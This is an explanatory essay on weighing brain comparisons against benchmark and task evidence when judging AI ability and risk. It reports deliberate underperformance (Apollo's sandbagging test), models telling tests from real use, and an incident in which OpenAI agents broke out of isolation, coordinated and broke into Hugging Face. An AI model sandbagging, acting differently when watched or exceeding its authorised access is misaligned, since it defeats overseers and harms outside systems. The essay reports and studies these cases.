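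Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus respond that a system can reproduce the patterns in human answers without the understanding that lets people cope with unfamiliar situations. The Turing test only weakly supports the comment's conclusion, since a few minutes of small talk require little of what people do at work. The comment's point about perfection is stronger, because no single person could pass every test that people set for AI, and a definition of "human-level" that excludes most adults is a poor one.

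Much of this dispute is about which range of abilities the word should cover. The *Nature* comment allows gaps because individual people have gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues count every gap in ten abilities that almost all adults have. An employer only needs to know whether the model can do the job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded in October that AI could not yet automate that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee either, although they had the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The *Nature* comment, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Epoch could all be correct, because each considers a different range of abilities.

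### How a score can mislead

A model may have seen the test items, or close copies, during training. The best check is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent the problem, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn haven't released theirs. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for cheating during the test. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models.

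Averages can hide uneven ability. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the kind of unevenness that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls "the jagged frontier" in its subtitle. The average of the two rates is 52%, which is far from the success rate on either kind of task. When scores vary widely between types of task, the overall score probably depends mostly on how many tasks of each type the designers included.

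Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and agents' work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference could behave differently when tested. Warning signs include written reasoning that mentions being tested and behaviour that changes when researchers make the setting more realistic.

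Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary inability. In 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents that gave it a reason to do well or badly. It got 99% right when high scores were desirable, but only 34% when they would have led developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Changing the incentive reveals the gap. Brief training on similar tasks can also reveal it, because a model that really lacks a skill won't learn it from a few examples. Open refusals are easier to handle. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight TasteVal problems, and leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the result.

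A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026. Once a benchmark is saturated, the remaining errors may reflect faults in the answer key as much as differences between models. Saturation also makes progress look slower than it is, because a model that scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 points, however much it improves.

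### Why task results are more direct evidence

Despite these faults, a benchmark result is more direct evidence about ability than any measurement of the brain. If current models could do 90% of remote freelance projects as well as a professional, and the index's projects are a fair sample, a score of 41.3% would be almost impossible, so the likelihood ratio is strongly against that claim. A brain score is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is close to 1. Synapse counts and FLOP/s are evidence about ability only if one guesses how size or speed translates into ability.

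People can also test the weak points of a benchmark comparison. If the human baseline looks too low, researchers can hire more skilled people or give them more time, and if the tasks look too tidy, they can add messy ones, as METR has done. Nobody can check the convention that one synapse equals one parameter in a similar way. Predictions from test tasks to other tasks can still be very wrong, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores show. But an employer who doubts that the Remote Labor Index resembles its own work can give a model last month's assignments and compare the results with what the staff produced.

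## Going from "near human-level" to a judgment about risk

A model that programs as well as a professional may be useful, dangerous, both or neither. To argue from its ability to a particular harm, one needs at least three more premises:

1. The system has the specific abilities that the harm requires.
2. The system, or someone using it, would apply those abilities to cause the harm.
3. The safeguards fail.

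These premises are similar to Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control but also cover misuse, where a person has the bad intention. Safeguards include training a model to refuse some requests, monitoring its actions with software, and using ordinary barriers such as locked laboratories.

The probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(use, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if used)

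Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 20% gives 1%. If someone raises the first from 50% to 60% because of a comparison with the brain, the result rises to 1.2%. Making safeguards fail half as often would lower it from 1% to 0.5%.

The factors can also affect each other, because a more capable system may be better at getting around its safeguards. To deal with this, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

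People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect AGI within a few years are unworried because they think it will change the physical world slowly. Slow change would leave more time to build and repair safeguards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species.

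### Why matching a brain is neither necessary nor sufficient

A program that finds flaws in software could help someone shut down a hospital's computers even if it couldn't fold a shirt or recognise a friend's voice. Computer Weekly's *The brain was never just a language model* contrasts the brain, a "fusion engine" that constantly combines sight, sound, touch and balance, with a language model, which has only one channel. The one-channel description may be fair for many models, but a model doesn't need all those senses to help someone break into a network.

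Matching a human brain isn't enough to cause serious harm either. Nearly every adult has a working one, but hardly any could cause a catastrophe alone. Most people don't want to, and the few who do usually lack the knowledge, money or access. A single copy of a machine that matched an average person in every way would be about as dangerous as an average person.

### Copies, speed and numbers

Software rarely exists as a single copy. It takes 20 years or more to raise and educate one engineer, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. At 100 tokens a second, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could in theory run this many copies of a model with 10^11 active parameters:

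10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^13 FLOP/s per copy) = 5 million copies

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the real number would be much lower. But even 1% of the estimate is 50,000, as many workers as a large company has. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company often describes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of these AIs matters as much as their ability, and comparing a model with one brain addresses only ability.

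Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. A trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others, whereas a con artist has to start again with each new victim. But a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every copy at once.

One researcher working ten times faster gets more done than ten researchers, who have to divide up the work and wait for each other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold speed-up to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people.

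Tests on a single copy can miss all of this. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone. The amount of compute used to run AIs also differs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use 10,000 times as much compute to run their AIs as members of the public do.

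### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some studies test the premises directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were taught only safety and how to use AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

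Three of the five tasks made up the main test. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

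Having a human brain doesn't guarantee that someone can complete laboratory work. In the internet group, 71 of the 76 people didn't finish, even though they had a laboratory and access to most of the world's published knowledge. The AI models in the trial were among the best at written biology tests, and models already did better than experts on some of those tests, but high scores didn't guarantee that they could get a beginner through the work either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

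"No significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI help doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, the chance of finding no significant difference was about 95%. The likelihood ratio for doubled odds against no effect is therefore:

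0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67

Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of doubled odds from 50% to 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting tripled odds, so the ratio in that case is 0.27 / 0.95, or about 0.28, which lowers 50% to 22%. Both probabilities should be a little lower still because the AI group did slightly worse.

The trial also measured only what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill at using them are improving. Still, for this harm, even an inconclusive trial is more useful than knowing how many synapses a model would need to match a brain.

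### METR's investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to prepare for everything else. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how far this speedup had gone. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

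METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure very uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Most of the tasks behind the index have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, though METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

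In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who knew only how capable the models were could easily have misjudged the risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about the other two premises, because the agents used their abilities in ways that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate them failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. A single incident shows that such things can happen, but not how often. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to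 log such incidents systematically, and to let independent researchers investigate what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. With such records, researchers could estimate the second premise from data instead of guessing.

### Combining several pieces of evidence

Readers often have to combine several comparisons into one judgment. Let H be the claim that by 2035 AI will be able to do any job a person can do at a computer, and suppose a reader starts with even odds on H. The likelihood ratios below are invented.

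| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for H |
|---|---|
| Hardware is fast enough to match a brain | 1.5 |
| Models' internal activity resembles the brain's | 1.1 |
| Models do well on a wide range of computer tasks | 5 |

Multiplying all three gives:

1 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 5 = 8.25

Odds of 8.25 to 1 are a probability of 89%. But multiplying is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether H is true. For example, learning that hardware is fast enough must not then make good task results more likely.

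That condition is hard to accept here. Fast hardware is evidence for H mainly because it makes capable models possible. Once we have tested the models and found them capable, we no longer need the hardware to estimate their capability. Similarly, a runner's resting pulse might help a coach guess whether she can finish a marathon in under three hours, but it adds almost nothing once the coach learns that she ran one in 2 hours 55 minutes last month.

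Statisticians say that the race result "screens off" the pulse. If task results completely screen off the other two comparisons, each of those has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows the task results, and the odds are 5 to 1, or 83%. The screening may be only partial. If hardware still contains a little information about how much further models can improve, and its remaining ratio is 1.1, the odds are 5.5 to 1, or 85%.

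Moving from 83% to 89% cuts the chance that H is false from 17% to 11%, without any new information. The same mistake can make AI look further away than the evidence supports. Someone might list four ways in which models differ from brains: they have fewer connections, use simpler units, need more training data and fall idle between conversations. If each gets a ratio of 0.8, together they give 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and the odds fall from 5:1 to about 2:1, a probability of about 67%. But if these differences stopped models from doing computer work, the task results would mostly show it already, so applying the ratios as well counts the same limitations twice.

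Screening-off also explains why brain comparisons deserved more weight in 2020. GPT-3 could do hardly any paid work by itself, which was about equally likely whether H was true or false. The task results of the time had a ratio near 1 and couldn't screen anything off. With the same invented numbers:

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 1 | 5 |
| Hardware, once task performance is known | 1.5 | 1 |
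| Similarity, once task performance is known | 1.1 | 1 |
| Odds of H, starting from even | 1.65 to 1 (62%) | 5 to 1 (83%) |

In 2020 the brain comparisons accounted for the estimate's entire rise from 50% to 62%, but by 2026 they no longer change it. Cotra's report on biological anchors reasonably became what Astral Codex Ten calls "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s", and she is just as reasonable to argue from measured progress now.

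The 83% is only a probability about ability. If a certain harm required exactly the ability to do any computer job, the earlier invented figures of 10% for use and 20% for failed safeguards would give a probability of harm of about 1.7%, compared with 1% if the odds of that ability were even. Measuring either of those figures better could easily matter more than further work on H.

### Three public claims

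In July 2026 the Chinese news site Sina carried 央证公开课's *AI终于知道自己很难超人类了* ("AI finally knows it will struggle to surpass humans"). The post said that one human brain cell can rival a complex AI system, and that the brain has nearly 100 billion such cells. The study it described, which Dolan also covered, compared simulated human neurons with rat neurons and didn't test any AI product.

Human neurons would be harder to imitate than rat neurons whether or not AI was about to match people at computer work, so the likelihood ratio for H is very close to 1. Multiplying one cell's complexity by 100 billion repeats the mistake of crediting a chip with one FLOP per transistor. Task results would also make most of any remaining information redundant. The post is even weaker as reassurance about risk. In the month it appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they had the abilities that this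 harm required, whatever their artificial neurons lacked.

The opposite claim is just as common. *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (Burnett, 2025) responds to a news report that Meta planned to develop an AI more powerful than the human brain. Burnett, a neuroscientist, objects that anything can be more powerful than anything else "if you don't care about the specifics". If "powerful" means arithmetic speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips already has about 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If it means ability, the report should have said which tasks the AI would do better than people.

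Either way, the news was about a plan, and a company competing for investors and staff has reason to announce an ambitious plan whether or not it is likely to succeed. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. It also leaves out what the system would be allowed to do and what would stop it from doing harm.

Cotra makes a much better case that AI is close. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In November 2026 she argued from the published findings that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument first works out how much faster AI must be making the researchers:

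1. Overall progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of this is due to AI, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. AI must therefore have multiplied labour by 2^2 to 3^2, or 4 to 9.
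3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. That raises the estimate to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits. If AI keeps improving and speeds up researchers more, progress could accelerate further.

This claim is about measured ability, so task results are the evidence for it and don't make it redundant. But squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all developers, and algorithms normally supply half of that progress, then algorithms must be improving 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that in the second step gives about 3 instead of 9.

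The likelihood ratio also depends on which arrival dates are being compared. A doubled pace is much more likely if superintelligence is one year away than if it is 40 years away. But it may be almost as likely at five years as at one, so the finding is strong evidence against very late dates and weak evidence for choosing between 2027 and 2031. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the earlier date, although Anthropic redacted the details.

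Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that the definition of powerful AI matters more when people expect it within a few years, because changing the definition can then double or triple the expected wait. She counts AI research as fully automated only if a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. A company whose staff work ten times faster with AI could still come to a halt without those staff. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon.

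People who take the same evidence seriously still disagree widely about the risk. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%, and another year of faster progress, this time on messy work, might be that strong. It would not settle their other main disagreement, about how well AI systems would treat people they greatly outnumber and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's systems is a good guide to that.
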